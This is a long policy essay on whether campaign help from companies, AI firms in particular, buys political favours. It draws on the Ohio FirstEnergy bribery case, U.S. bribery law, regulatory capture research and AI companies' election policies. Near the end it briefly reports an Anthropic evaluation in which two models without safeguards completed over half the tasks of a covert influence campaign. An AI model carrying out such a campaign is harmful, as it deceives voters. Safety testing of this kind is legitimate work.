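The evidence that donations affect laws is weak. Kalla and Broockman cite a survey of research on campaign money in which more than three quarters of the results were inconclusive or pointed the opposite way. This may be partly because some influence is hard to observe. Many researchers have studied floor votes in Congress, but Jayachandran points out that a legislator can help a donor less visibly by stopping a bill before it reaches the floor or adding an obscure clause.

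Most of the American evidence also concerns small sums, since a company's political committee may give a candidate only $5,000 per election. Independent spending has no such limit, and the AI industry's super PACs rely on it. Kenkel and Meisels argue that groups may spend independently to gain influence with the winner as well as to affect the result. A group that cared only about who won could save its money and let other groups pay. Yet about 45 percent of House candidates in contested elections since 2004 have had at least two outside groups spending on their behalf. If this spending does gain influence, a winning candidate may feel indebted to a committee that was not allowed to coordinate with her campaign, and she may find several million dollars of support harder to ignore than $5,000.

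## Court cases and the evidence on regulatory capture

The best-documented case of a company turning electoral help into a law comes from Ohio. Between 2017 and 2020, the electric utility FirstEnergy and its affiliates paid about $60 million to a group that Larry Householder, a Republican state legislator, secretly controlled. Householder became speaker of the Ohio House of Representatives in January 2019. That July the legislature passed House Bill 6, which promised more than $1 billion of electricity customers' money to two nuclear plants. Prosecutors used bank records, text messages and secret recordings to show in unusual detail how the two sides kept each other to a deal they could not put in a contract.

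### How FirstEnergy got its law

The two plants, Davis-Besse and Perry, were losing money, and FirstEnergy's requests for state help had stalled in the legislature in 2017. Householder had been speaker in the early 2000s and wanted the job back. House members elect the speaker, so he needed more members who would vote for him.

In early 2017, one of Householder's associates set up Generation Now, a nonprofit that could spend money on politics without naming its donors. FirstEnergy began paying it $250,000 a quarter, and paid much more during the 2018 elections, when the group backed about 20 House candidates whom Householder expected to support him. Most of them won. The House then elected him speaker by 52 votes to 46, so three members switching sides would have produced a tie.

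Householder's allies introduced House Bill 6 three months later. The House passed the final version with 51 votes, one more than required.

The largest payments came when opponents of the law began collecting signatures for a referendum to repeal it. According to prosecutors, Generation Now received about $38 million to defeat the petition. It ran advertisements suggesting that the Chinese government was behind the repeal effort, and it hired away signature collectors. Matt Borges, a lobbyist who had once chaired the state Republican Party, paid $15,000 to a man working on the petition, hoping to get inside information. The man had already gone to the FBI and was recording their conversations. The petition failed, but in July 2020 federal agents arrested Householder, Borges and three others.

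The legislature repealed the nuclear subsidy in 2021, before the plants had received any of it, but other parts of the law lasted longer. House Bill 6 cost customers about half a billion dollars, gutted the state's clean energy standards and subsidised two coal plants from the 1950s, according to Canary Media's *Supreme Court won’t hear appeal in Ohio utility bribery case*.

A jury convicted Householder and Borges in March 2023. Householder was sentenced to 20 years for a scheme to elect allies, secure power, pass the bailout and defend it from repeal (Associated Press, *Supreme Court denies appeal of ex-Ohio House speaker’s and lobbyist’s convictions*, 2026). Borges got five years and was due for release in November 2026. A federal appeals court found no errors that justified reversing either conviction (Bloomberg Government, *Ex-Ohio House Speaker’s $60 Million RICO Conviction Upheld*,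 2025). In April 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case, which left the convictions in place without settling the legal questions the two men had raised. Householder's lawyer told WOSU that he would go back to seeking a presidential pardon (*Supreme Court denies appeal of Larry Householder's conviction*, 2026). In 2021 FirstEnergy admitted its part in the scheme and agreed to pay a $230 million penalty.

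FirstEnergy paid Householder in instalments, so it did not have to rely on his gratitude. It could stop paying if he failed to deliver, and he had a reason to deliver as long as he wanted the next instalment. Robinson and Verdier would expect a lasting exchange to work this way. Even after the bill passed, the two sides still needed each other to defeat the referendum. Nobody can tell what Householder would have done for FirstEnergy out of gratitude alone, because he never stopped needing its money.

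His allies in the House are a better test. Generation Now's money had helped to elect many of them, but nine days after his arrest the House voted 90 to 0 to remove him as speaker. Any debt they owed him mattered less to them than distancing themselves from the scandal. Some loyalty may have survived, since the House did not expel him until June 2021, and 21 members voted against expulsion.

The arrangement might also have grown. Prosecutors said that in early 2020 Householder's group was working on a ballot measure to change Ohio's term limits, which could have let him stay in power for up to 16 more years. That would have given FirstEnergy a friendly speaker for much longer and a reason to help keep him in office. The plan ended within months, when he was arrested.

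Organisations that channel such money can keep operating after a scandal. Anderson (2026), in *Pro-Husted Super PACs received $2 million this year from 501(c)(4) groups*, found that two nonprofits had given $2 million to super PACs supporting Senator Jon Husted of Ohio. FirstEnergy had secretly funded both nonprofits during the 2018 elections. Because such groups can keep their donors secret, the public cannot easily find out who supplied the money in 2026.

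### When the favour is a campaign service

Odebrecht, a Brazilian construction company, paid for campaign strategy, which is closer to what an AI company could offer. In 2016 it admitted paying about $788 million in bribes in twelve countries. João Santana and Mônica Moura, a married couple, ran winning presidential campaigns in Brazil, Venezuela, El Salvador and the Dominican Republic. They told prosecutors that Odebrecht had secretly covered part of their fees. Odebrecht was also building metro lines, power stations and other public works in the region.

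A candidate who accepts help like this never has to handle any money. The company pays the strategist, perhaps through a foreign bank account, and the candidate gets better advertisements and advice. An AI company could do the same by paying a consultant to run a candidate's campaign using its model.

The candidate may feel grateful to the strategist rather than the company. Odebrecht seems to have dealt with this problem by stating its terms. One of its executives testified that he had agreed to put $35 million into Nicolás Maduro's 2013 presidential campaign in Venezuela in return for priority for the company's projects there.

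Governments could repay Odebrecht gradually by renegotiating its contracts. *The Ways of Corruption in Infrastructure* (Campos, Engel et al., 2021) found that after signing, costs rose much more on Odebrecht projects where the company had paid bribes than on those where it had not. Each renegotiation gave officials something new to grant or withhold, so the company had a reason to stay on good terms with them after the election.

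Much of the evidence about Odebrecht comes from people who testified in return for lighter sentences. In 2023 a justice of Brazil's Supreme Court ruled that Brazilian courts could not use the payment records the company had handed over. In 2025 a Peruvian court sentenced former president Ollanta Humala to 15 years in prison for laundering campaign money, some of it from Odebrecht. That charge did not require prosecutors to prove what the company had received in return.

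Cases that reach court are a biased sample. Investigators learnt about the Ohio scheme partly because Borges offered money to someone who reported him, and about Odebrecht's payments partly because its bribery department kept records. A company that helped a governor and never mentioned the liability bill would leave no similar evidence. American prosecutors also have to prove an agreement, so they tend to bring cases in which somebody stated one. Prosecuted cases therefore make political favours look more explicit than they usually are. They prove that a company can obtain a law in exchange for electoral help, but they don't show how often this happens or how often a company gives such help and gets nothing.

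### What American law forbids

Householder testified that he had supported the bailout because he thought it was good for Ohio, and that FirstEnergy's payments were ordinary political donations. By his account, FirstEnergy had chosen a politician who already agreed with it. The jury did not believe him, but the defence was sensible because American law strongly protects donors and politicians who simply agree with each other.

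In *McCormick v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court held that an official who accepts a campaign contribution commits extortion only if it was given in return for an explicit promise to do, or not to do, something official. The promise doesn't have to be said aloud. Justice Anthony Kennedy explained a year later, in *Evans v. United States*, that people could otherwise get around the law with "knowing winks and nods". But a jury must still find that both sides understood there was an exchange. Householder asked the Supreme Court to revisit how specific the evidence of an agreement must be (Bloomberg Law, *Justices Won’t Review Ex-Ohio House Speaker’s RICO Case*, 2026). The Justice Department replied that his case was a poor one for deciding the question (Bloomberg Law, *Ex-Ohio House Speaker’s RICO Conviction Should Stand, DOJ Says*, 2026).

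*McDonnell v. United States* (2016) narrowed what counts as an official act in a corruption case. Bob McDonnell, then governor of Virginia, and his wife had accepted about $175,000 in gifts and loans from a businessman who wanted state universities to study his dietary supplement. McDonnell arranged meetings for him and hosted an event at the governor's mansion. The Supreme Court unanimously threw out his conviction. It held that an "official act" must be a decision or action on a specific matter that is before the government and involves a formal use of its power. Setting up a meeting or hosting an event does not count by itself, but pressing another official to make such a decision does.

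This leaves the best-supported benefit of donating, the better meetings that Kalla and Broockman found, largely outside bribery law.

*Snyder v. United States* (2024) concerned rewards paid to officials after they act. James Snyder was mayor of Portage, Indiana, when the city bought five rubbish trucks from a local company for about $1.1 million. The company later paid him $13,000, which he said was a consulting fee. The Supreme Court ruled, by six votes to three, that the main federal bribery law covering state and local officials forbids a reward for a past act only if the two sides agreed on it before the act. States and cities may still ban such rewards, and a separate federal law bans them for federal officials.

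For the governor and the AI company, the position is roughly this:

| What happens | Does federal bribery law forbid it? |
| --- | --- |
| She promises a veto in return for campaign help | Yes |
| She gives the company's lobbyists a meeting because it helped her | Not if she does nothing more |
| She vetoes the bill out of gratitude, with no agreement | No |
| She vetoes the bill, and the company later gives her an unpromised gift | No, but state law may; if she were a federal official, yes |

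The company and the governor therefore have a strong reason never to discuss what she owes. Silence protects them from prosecutors but makes the debt harder to enforce. The company can see that she signed the liability bill, but it may not know whether she was breaking an understanding or never thought there was one. She can say she didn't realise the bill mattered so much. If the company tells her too precisely what it expected, it creates the evidence a prosecutor needs.

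Stokes's formula for selling votes can give a rough idea of how much vague terms weaken the company's leverage. In the formula, q is the chance that a party catches a voter who cheats. Here it can stand for the chance that the company treats a politician's refusal as a broken promise rather than an honest misunderstanding. Suppose vagueness lowers q from 1 to 0.5. If the governor's patience δ is 0.9, the share of the help's value that the company can demand in return falls from 0.90 to 0.82, a loss of about 9%. If δ is 0.5, because she may soon lose or retire, the share falls from 0.50 to 0.33, a loss of about a third.

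The parties can also avoid the problem of enforcement. A company that cannot safely state its terms does better to help candidates who would veto the bill anyway, so bribery law probably encourages companies to select politicians who already agree with them. It may also encourage threats, since a company that lets a governor know it might support her opponent has not offered her a gift, and bribery law was not designed to cover such threats.

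### What counts as capture

An industry can get what it wants from a government without anyone committing a crime. Researchers usually study this as regulatory capture.

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of regulatory capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit, because a government can give them subsidies, keep out new competitors, restrict substitutes and fix prices. In return, the industries provide the votes and resources that political parties need. These resources include campaign contributions, services such as a businessman running a fund-raising committee, and jobs for party workers. An AI company that lends engineers to a campaign is providing a service of this kind.

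Stigler also explained why a small industry can beat a large public. The industry gains a lot and knows it, while each voter loses too little to learn about the issue and act on it. House Bill 6 would have charged a household up to 85 cents a month for the nuclear plants, or about $10 a year. Few people would spend a weekend collecting signatures to save that much, but the plants stood to gain about $150 million a year.

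The word "capture" would mean very little if it covered every law that helps an industry. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), thought that researchers often alleged capture without enough evidence. They defined it as a process that consistently or repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and towards the interests of the regulated industry, through the industry's intent and action. To establish capture, a researcher must define the public interest in terms that others could dispute. The researcher must then show that policy moved away from it towards what the industry wanted, and that the industry intended this change and acted effectively enough to have caused much of it.

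House Bill 6 meets this test fairly well, because its nuclear bailout probably moved policy away from the public interest. The law also subsidised coal plants and weakened the rules on renewable energy, which makes little sense as climate policy. The two nuclear plants kept running after the legislature repealed their subsidy, although a federal tax credit has been available for nuclear power produced since the start of 2024. A legislator could still honestly have wanted to save the plants, since they produce electricity without carbon emissions and employ many people.

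The change in policy is clear, because the legislature had failed to pass a bailout before Householder became speaker. FirstEnergy admitted acting deliberately. The votes for both the speaker and the bill were so close that FirstEnergy's money could easily have made the difference, though nobody can know how the 2018 elections would have gone without it.

The condition that the process be consistent or repeated is harder to meet with a single law. But FirstEnergy also admitted paying $4.3 million to Samuel Randazzo shortly before he became chairman of Ohio's utilities commission, which regulated the company. Randazzo pleaded not guilty and died before his trial. If FirstEnergy's account is right, it was trying to influence both the legislature that made the rules and the official who applied them, which is closer to capture than paying for one law.

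### How AI companies influence policy

*Law Proofing the Future*, a 2026 article, lists reasons why AI may be especially prone to regulatory capture. The technology changes quickly, a few firms hold most of the resources, and those firms know much more about the technology than regulators do. Lawmakers who know they lack expertise ask the companies for it. Capture can happen in these ways without a politician owing anyone a favour.

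The most direct evidence on how AI companies actually do this comes from Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024). They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with experts on AI policy, including congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks. They invited nobody who worked for a company developing general-purpose AI. Each interviewee saw a table of possible channels of influence and said which were most relevant. The most common answers were:

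| Channel | Interviews that named it |
| --- | --- |
| Agenda-setting, or influencing which issues policymakers consider | 15 of 17 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Managing the information that policymakers receive | 9 |
| Policymakers' respect for the industry's status | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

None of the six channels that interviewees named most often has to involve an election. Donations and gifts appeared in the researchers' framework but were not among those six. If the interviewees were right, AI companies in early 2024 gained influence mainly by shaping what policymakers knew and thought, and much less through favours politicians owed them.

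The interviews may understate electoral influence. Wei and colleagues set aside private threats as less relevant to the United States, but a threat to fund a politician's opponent is the kind of influence that Chamon and Kaplan thought would not appear in public records. People who work on policy are also more likely to see a lobbyist's memo than to hear a donor talk to a campaign manager. The interviews took place before the AI industry set up its own super PACs, so experts might give different answers now.

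Stigler expected established firms to seek strict rules that would keep competitors out, but most of the experts interviewed feared that AI companies would get weak rules or none at all. Politicians can bring about either outcome by doing nothing. Most interviewees did not think that American AI policy had already been captured, and Wei and colleagues warned against claiming that it had been while the debate was still going on.

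A newer analysis, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), draws on 100 news articles instead of interviews. It sorts the industry's methods into 27 mechanisms and identifies 249 instances of them. The most common kinds were attempts to shape how people talk about AI, and violations or doubtful readings of existing laws. One of the companies' most common arguments was that regulation stifles innovation. The paper also covers political donations, including Elon Musk's $250 million to groups supporting Donald Trump in 2024.

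Birhane and her colleagues call the situation an emergency, but they say that their study does not measure how much capture occurs. A count like theirs depends on what journalists choose to report, and a private understanding between a company and a governor will seldom make the news. Even when a company is found to have used a method of influence, Carpenter and Moss's test also requires evidence that policy changed as a result and that the public was worse off.

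### A bill written by an AI company

In 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, drafted a federal AI safety bill and gave it to members of Congress. Politico published the confidential draft on October 16, citing three people with knowledge of the efforts, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026).

Anthropic's leaked draft bill would let the government block an AI model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could suspend a model, and it would have to persuade a federal court first. The draft would also override some state laws on AI safety, as Stanciuc (2026)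 explains in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Independent evaluators would check the companies' models, and the companies could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result.

Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced in July. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objected that evaluators could certify themselves and that the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expected evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding checks. The draft would require a court to consider how blocking a model would harm its developer and users, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that nothing told the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. He thought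 the draft probably made it harder to get a court to restrict a model than under existing law. Hashim did credit the draft with good provisions on company security, loss of containment and AI systems that automate AI research.

Anthropic's public position had been stricter in at least one respect. In the framework it published in June 2026, Anthropic mentioned licensing evaluators as one of the jobs Congress might take over from the states. It also wanted any override of state law to be narrow, with ambiguous cases decided in the states' favour.

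Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied in a statement that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said that policymakers had asked what the company's ideas would look like as a bill, and that the draft went to a small number of offices and left out some things Anthropic wanted. He promised to rewrite the part on state laws, which he called "not precise enough". He defended the role of the courts, arguing that the power to halt a model is large and someone might abuse it, but agreed that the standard should not be so high that nobody ever uses the power. He said that the damage thresholds came from California law, and that a company could be held liable even if the damage fell below them. Mowshowitz was not persuaded, and thought that a government facing an irreversible danger should be able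 to take a model down first and argue about it later.

If Cimino's account is right, congressional offices wanted legislative text and Anthropic had people who could write it, so the company did not need anyone to owe it a favour. Hall and Deardorff described this kind of help for busy legislators. It is also the kind of influence that the experts in the 2024 interviews named most often, because whoever supplies the first draft has a lot of say over what everyone else argues about.

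The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reports that when Anthropic published its framework in June, it was in court against the Pentagon, which had blacklisted it as a supply chain risk. Hashim suggested that this explained the draft, because a company targeted by an unpredictable executive would want judges to protect it from the next order. On that reading, Anthropic was responding to a threat from politicians rather than calling in favours they owed it. Anthropic also spends money on elections, so some politicians may have hoped for its support or feared its opposition, but the critics' main complaints don't depend on that spending.

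Carpenter and Moss's test also gives no reason to call this capture yet. Critics and the company disagree about whether the draft serves the public, and policy has not changed because Congress has not passed it. If Congress did pass a similar bill, the best evidence of leverage would be support from legislators who had previously argued for stricter rules. The company's access does not seem to have persuaded many people so far. Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* reported in December 2026 that the latest proposals from Anthropic's chief executive had been received coolly outside the company.

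## What campaign technology companies gained from politicians

Technology companies supplied campaigns with staff, advertising and databases long before chatbots could write speeches, and they are the nearest precedent for an AI company that helps politicians win. In 2016, Facebook, Google and Twitter lent employees to presidential campaigns, and Donald Trump's campaign made heavy use of them. Federal agencies sued two of the three companies before Trump left office.

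### Staff inside the 2016 campaigns

The main study of this work is Kreiss and McGregor's *Technology Firms Shape Political Communication* (2018). They interviewed employees of Facebook, Google, Twitter and Microsoft and the campaigns' digital directors, and watched the companies at the Democratic convention in Philadelphia. They did 14 in-depth interviews with senior people, according to Endeavors' *Hashtag Politics* (2017), an article from Kreiss's university.

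The companies hired people with backgrounds in Republican or Democratic politics, so that each campaign could deal with someone from its own side. Besides selling advertisements, these employees suggested which voters to target and what to show them, sometimes down to a particular photo for Instagram. Google came up with the idea of livestreaming a day on the campaign trail for Rand Paul, a senator who was struggling to stand out in the Republican primary, and his team visited its headquarters to work on it. According to the Benton Institute's *How Facebook, Google and Twitter 'embeds' helped Trump in 2016*, the companies' staff also looked through candidates' calendars and recommended when to advertise around speeches. Microsoft mostly provided less visible services, such as the email and livestream technology for the Democratic convention.

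Hillary Clinton's campaign had more than 200 digital staff and needed less of this help than Trump's small team. Trump's advertising director, Gary Coby, told Kreiss and McGregor that he required companies that wanted his business to send people to the campaign's office in Texas (quoted in BuzzFeed News' *Forget Russian Trolls. Facebook's Own Staff Helped Win The Election*).

Coby was speaking as a large customer. The campaign spent nearly $90 million, half of its advertising budget, on digital platforms. By Blau's reasoning, it owed the companies nothing for advertisements it had paid for. It also owed them little for the free advice, since the platforms earned more when advertisements attracted more clicks.

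Technology company employees told Kreiss and McGregor that good relationships with candidates would help with lobbying, because some of those candidates would later have the power to regulate the companies. *Partisan Programming*, a report by the watchdog group Campaign for Accountability, adds that lending staff to campaigns gave Facebook and Google useful intelligence for their lobbyists. An AI company that lent engineers to a governor's campaign would probably have similar motives.

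Nobody knows whether the help changed the result. Trump's digital director said Facebook had played a "critical role", and Kreiss and McGregor thought the help might have been decisive but admitted this was speculation. Trump won by fewer than 80,000 votes across three states, so even a small effect could have been enough.

Cambridge Analytica, a British consultancy that also worked for Trump, made a bolder claim with less evidence. It said it could match political messages to voters' personalities, and it had obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users through a researcher's quiz app. Britain's data protection regulator reviewed the company's files and reported in 2020 that its methods were mostly standard. Its predictions were probably much less accurate for people outside its training data, and some of its own staff doubted them. The company had closed in 2018, after the press revealed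 how it got the data. A candidate who believed its claims might have felt indebted to it for votes it had not won.

### What the companies got from the winner

The Trump administration did little to protect the companies. In April 2018, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, faced about ten hours of hostile questions from Republican-controlled committees. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) $5 billion over its handling of users' data. The commission's three Republicans accepted the settlement and its two Democrats wanted something harsher, which could be a sign of leniency. But it was by far the largest privacy penalty the agency had imposed.

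Relations got worse in 2020. In May, Twitter attached fact-checking labels to two of Trump's posts, and two days later he signed an order meant to narrow Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users write. The Justice Department sued Google in October for monopolising internet search. In December the FTC sued to make Facebook give up Instagram and WhatsApp. That month Trump vetoed the annual defence bill, partly because it did not repeal Section 230, and Congress overrode him.

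These actions might have been harsher if the companies had never helped Trump. The companies also got a large cut in corporate tax in 2017, but so did every other corporation. The best evidence for a hidden benefit is that Congress passed few of the bills aimed at them. A Senate committee approved the most threatening one, the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, with support from both parties in January 2022, but the full Senate never voted on it. That inaction could have been a returned favour, but advice given to Trump's campaign in 2016 is an unlikely reason for it, because by 2022 Democrats ran the Senate, Trump was out of office, and the companies were spending heavily on lobbyists.

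The federal government also filed antitrust suits against Amazon in 2023 and Apple in 2024, though neither company was in the study. Lending staff to campaigns therefore doesn't seem to have determined which large technology companies the government sued.

Trump's administration did not treat the companies as friends, probably for several reasons. Facebook said it had offered Clinton the same help, so Trump had no special favour to repay. His supporters also came to believe that the platforms were censoring conservatives, and this newer grievance mattered more to them than advice from the last election. Any gratitude may have gone to individuals rather than to the companies. James Barnes, a Facebook employee who had worked closely with Trump's campaign, later left the company and joined a group trying to defeat Trump in 2020.

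In 2018 Facebook stopped sending staff to campaigns' offices, but Trump still depended on its advertising system. Facebook could not easily use this dependence against him, because refusing to sell advertisements to one candidate would have looked like proof of bias and cost the company revenue. Facebook and Twitter did suspend his accounts in January 2021, after the attack on the Capitol, and he sued them that July.

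### The database that Democrats could not leave

NGP VAN provides the database in which most Democratic campaigns keep their voter records. Volunteers use it to find out which doors to knock on and to record what people tell them. Campaigns have depended on the company for years with very little gratitude towards it.

The best-known case of someone losing access began on Wednesday, December 16, 2015, when a software bug let Democratic presidential campaigns see each other's private data. A Bernie Sanders staffer looked at the Hillary Clinton campaign's data, and the Sanders campaign fired him. The Democratic National Committee (DNC), the party's national organisation, then cut off the whole Sanders campaign from the voter file. The DNC said it would restore access once the campaign explained the incident and proved it had disposed of the data, according to MPR News' *Bernie Sanders campaign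 sues DNC over blocked voter file* (2015). The first contest, in Iowa, was less than seven weeks away.

Sanders could not simply buy another database, because this one held his own campaign's notes. His campaign complained in a statement that the party was denying it "access to our own data" (The American Presidency Project). The campaign sued on Friday, claiming losses of $600,000 a day (Truthdig, *Bernie Sanders' Campaign Triumphs Over DNC Effort to Block Access*). The DNC restored the campaign's access late that night, as a deadline in the case approached (VTDigger, 2015).

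WGBH's *DNC Restores Sanders Campaign's Access To Voter Files After Data Breach* (2015) reports that both sides said they had won. Sanders's campaign manager thought the DNC had been afraid of losing in court, since the information his team handed over on Friday was essentially what it had already emailed on Thursday. The DNC said the campaign had finally complied with its request.

The party ordered the suspension, and NGP VAN was only its vendor. If an AI company sold its tools through a national party, the party might gain leverage over candidates while the company gained none. The suspension also lasted only about two days. A candidate with a contract and a lawyer can go to court to compel a supplier, and reporters will cover the dispute. A supplier that waited until the last weekend of a campaign to cut off a candidate would leave much less time for this.

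NGP VAN has since become a worse deal for the party. The private equity firm Apax bought it from another private equity firm in 2021 and merged it into a new company, Bonterra. The owners then cut nearly 350 jobs in a single year, just as campaigns were preparing for the 2024 elections, according to Lacy's *Private Equity Is Destroying Democrats' Campaign Tech*. The DNC and the presidential campaign depended on the system so heavily that when it had serious problems in the summer of 2024, they sent their own engineers to the company for months to keep it running, according to an encyclopedia article, *NGP VAN*.

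Since at least 2017, Democrats have been trying to rely less on NGP VAN, the campaign software now owned by Bonterra. That year, a group of start-ups began pressing the DNC to open up its voter data. The DNC asked for proposals for new tools in April 2025, ran pilots with the Virginia and New Jersey parties before that year's elections, and backed four products in October. But in early 2026 the large activist group Indivisible decided to stay with Bonterra for another election because switching would cost too much and take too long. The Connector's *Why Are We Still Living with VANxiety?*, a newsletter article by a longtime critic of the system, reports that volunteers who canvass with one of the rival products are 10 to 20 percent more productive.

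The Connector estimates that about $10 million would get the new tools ready. The party's three main national committees paid NGP VAN more than $500,000 in the first two months of 2026. At that rate, $10 million is roughly three years of their fees. This is a small sum for a party that spends billions on elections, but no single campaign has a reason to pay it, since a campaign lasts a year or two and the benefits would mostly go to later candidates. Julia Barnes, who runs a cooperative that buys technology for about a hundred progressive groups, says those groups also lack the money to retrain their people.

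NGP VAN's visible gains from politicians are fees and patience. It does not seem to have used its position to obtain favourable laws, and it would have trouble doing so. Its general manager told the trade magazine Campaigns & Elections that one test of a new product is whether it helps to elect more Democrats. A company with that reputation can't credibly threaten to work for Republicans, and it would lose its market if it abandoned Democrats. It therefore has little to threaten its customers with, though it can overcharge or neglect them, much as the brokers in Paraguay could keep some of the money meant for buying votes.

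### A gift that made enemies

Zuckerberg's best-known help with an election went to state and local election offices rather than to any candidate. In 2020, he and his wife, Priscilla Chan, gave about $400 million to two nonprofits, which passed it on to the offices. The pandemic had made elections more expensive to run, and the offices spent the money on things like protective equipment, extra poll workers and processing postal ballots.

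Election offices in both Republican and Democratic areas received grants, but many Republicans believed the money was meant to raise turnout in Democratic cities. More than two dozen states have since banned or restricted private funding for election offices. Trump threatened Zuckerberg with jail over the donation, which *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) describes as politically neutral. In August 2024, Zuckerberg told the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee that he did not plan to make a similar donation that year.

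The Democrats who had supposedly benefited gave him nothing in return. Under President Joe Biden, the FTC revised and continued its suit against Facebook. A politician who thinks she would have won anyway won't feel she owes anyone, but the loser may blame anyone who could have helped her win. An AI company that helps a governor win by one point should therefore expect her opponent's party to remember the help, perhaps for longer than she does. If that party later wins the legislature, it can pass the liability bill and override her veto.

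### When free technology counts as a donation

American companies that help federal candidates with technology also cannot charge them less than the usual price, because the discount would be an illegal in-kind contribution. The usual price is hard to determine for something that a company gives away.

The Federal Election Commission (FEC) answers such questions in advisory opinions, in which it tells an organisation in advance whether a plan would be legal. Others may rely on an opinion if their own plans are the same in every way that matters. The FEC's *Advisory Opinion 2022-14* (2022), on a request from Google, reviews the main precedents:

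| Company | What it wanted to offer campaigns | The FEC's answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CompuServe, 1996 | Free use of an online service that customers normally paid for | An in-kind contribution |
| Meetup, 2004 | A basic service that was free for everybody | Allowed, since the usual price was zero |
| Microsoft, 2018 | Extra security at no charge, which the general public could not get | Allowed, since it protected the company's brand and gave it data on threats |
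| Area 1 Security, 2019 | Cheap or free security on the same terms as for similar nonpolitical clients | Allowed |
| Google, 2022 | A way for campaign emails to avoid Gmail's usual spam filters | Allowed |

Under Google's plan, campaigns' mass emails would skip the usual spam detection. When the first email arrived, Google would ask the recipient whether to keep delivering them, and later ones would reach the inbox unless the recipient had said no. Google planned to offer this only to committees of both parties at first. The FEC accepted that Google had commercial reasons for the plan, such as testing a feature and protecting its brand. It approved the plan by four votes to one, according to MediaPost's *FEC Gives Google Green Light*, after also considering a draft that would have called the plan an illegal contribution.

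The test therefore depends heavily on a company's motive. In the Microsoft case, the FEC said the offer had to be commercial and "not merely for promotional consideration or to generate goodwill". A company that hoped to collect a favour later would want goodwill. But most offers that create goodwill also have some business purpose, and the FEC has to judge largely by what the company says. Facebook and Google could have claimed a business purpose for their embedded staff, since large advertisers of all kinds get help from dedicated employees.

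A chatbot that an AI company offered free to everyone would probably be treated like Meetup's basic service. A $200 subscription that the company gave only to candidates would look more like CompuServe's offer. Free early access to an unreleased model is harder to classify. The company could say that campaigns were testing the model, as Google did with its filter, and that argument would be stronger if both parties could join. These are federal rules, and a governor's race would come under state law.

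Candidates owe a company less when it offers the same help to both parties, because each knows that her opponent could have had it too. The offer can still benefit one side more than the other. Facebook offered its help to both Clinton and Trump, but it was more useful to Trump's campaign, which had fewer staff.

Google's pilot also earned it little gratitude. The pilot was partly a response to Republican accusations that Gmail sent more of their fundraising emails to spam, and people may not feel grateful when a company offers to stop doing something they think has harmed them. The Republican National Committee did not join the pilot, and it sued Google over its spam filter ten weeks after the FEC's decision. A judge later dismissed the suit.

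### What AI companies let campaigns do

Several AI companies have limited how campaigns may use their products, and OpenAI's limits are among the most detailed. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* lets campaigns use its tools to write internal memos, analyse data, check compliance and draft speeches that a person will deliver. Campaigns may not use the tools to produce campaign messages at scale, run chatbots that talk to voters, or decide which voter should get which message. Tailored messages break the rules even if a person checks each one first. OpenAI also refuses political advertisements, and confirmed this two weeks before the 2026 midterms in an update to *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026).

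In 2024 Anthropic prohibited any use of its products for campaigning or lobbying. Its *Usage policy update* (2025) dropped the general ban from September 2025, after users complained that it blocked legitimate research and political writing, but kept restrictions on deception and on targeting voters. Its *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) gives "creating campaign content" as an example of a legitimate request that its Claude models should fulfil. Its *Usage Policy* still forbids fake personas, false information about candidates, and mass automated messages to voters that hide their artificial origin.

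The same update describes a test of whether models could plan and run a covert influence campaign with no human prompting. Anthropic's latest models refused nearly every task when safeguards were on. Two of them completed more than half of the tasks without safeguards, although Anthropic thought they would still need a lot of human direction to run such a campaign in practice.

Google's rules for the 2026 midterms deal mainly with deception. Richardson (2026), in *How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections*, says political advertisers must verify their identity and disclose synthetic content. Google also offers campaigns free security tools and lessons in using AI responsibly, which it provides through its training centre and partners.

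When Bernard compared the companies in June 2026, Meta had published nothing about election safeguards for its AI models except a ban on using Llama models for disinformation. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had no clear election policy, and its chatbot would reportedly endorse candidates.

If the software that chose which voters the governor's volunteers should call also picked a message for each voter, it might break OpenAI's rules. Anthropic restricts voter targeting too. Such rules limit what a developer can do for a politician through its product, but not how its owners spend their own money. The rules are also easy to change, since Anthropic went from a complete ban to accepting campaign content in about 16 months.

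Rules like these could give a company leverage over candidates. If it can suspend any campaign for a vaguely defined violation, it can be strict with one candidate and lenient with another. A suspended candidate will find it hard to prove unfair treatment because she cannot see how the company handled other campaigns.

### How easily campaigns could switch

Much of the AI that Democratic campaigns used in 2026 was built into software they already had. In August, NGP VAN introduced a tool that turns a description in ordinary language of the people staff are looking for into a database search. The user approves the search before it runs. *NGP VAN Wants Campaigns to Chat With Its CRM* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that the company had also released a tool that looks for errors in campaign finance reports and another that connects outside AI tools to its data. A volunteer who commented on The Connector's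 article described an app from the group Swing Left that lets canvassers dictate what a voter told them and uses AI to find common concerns in an area.

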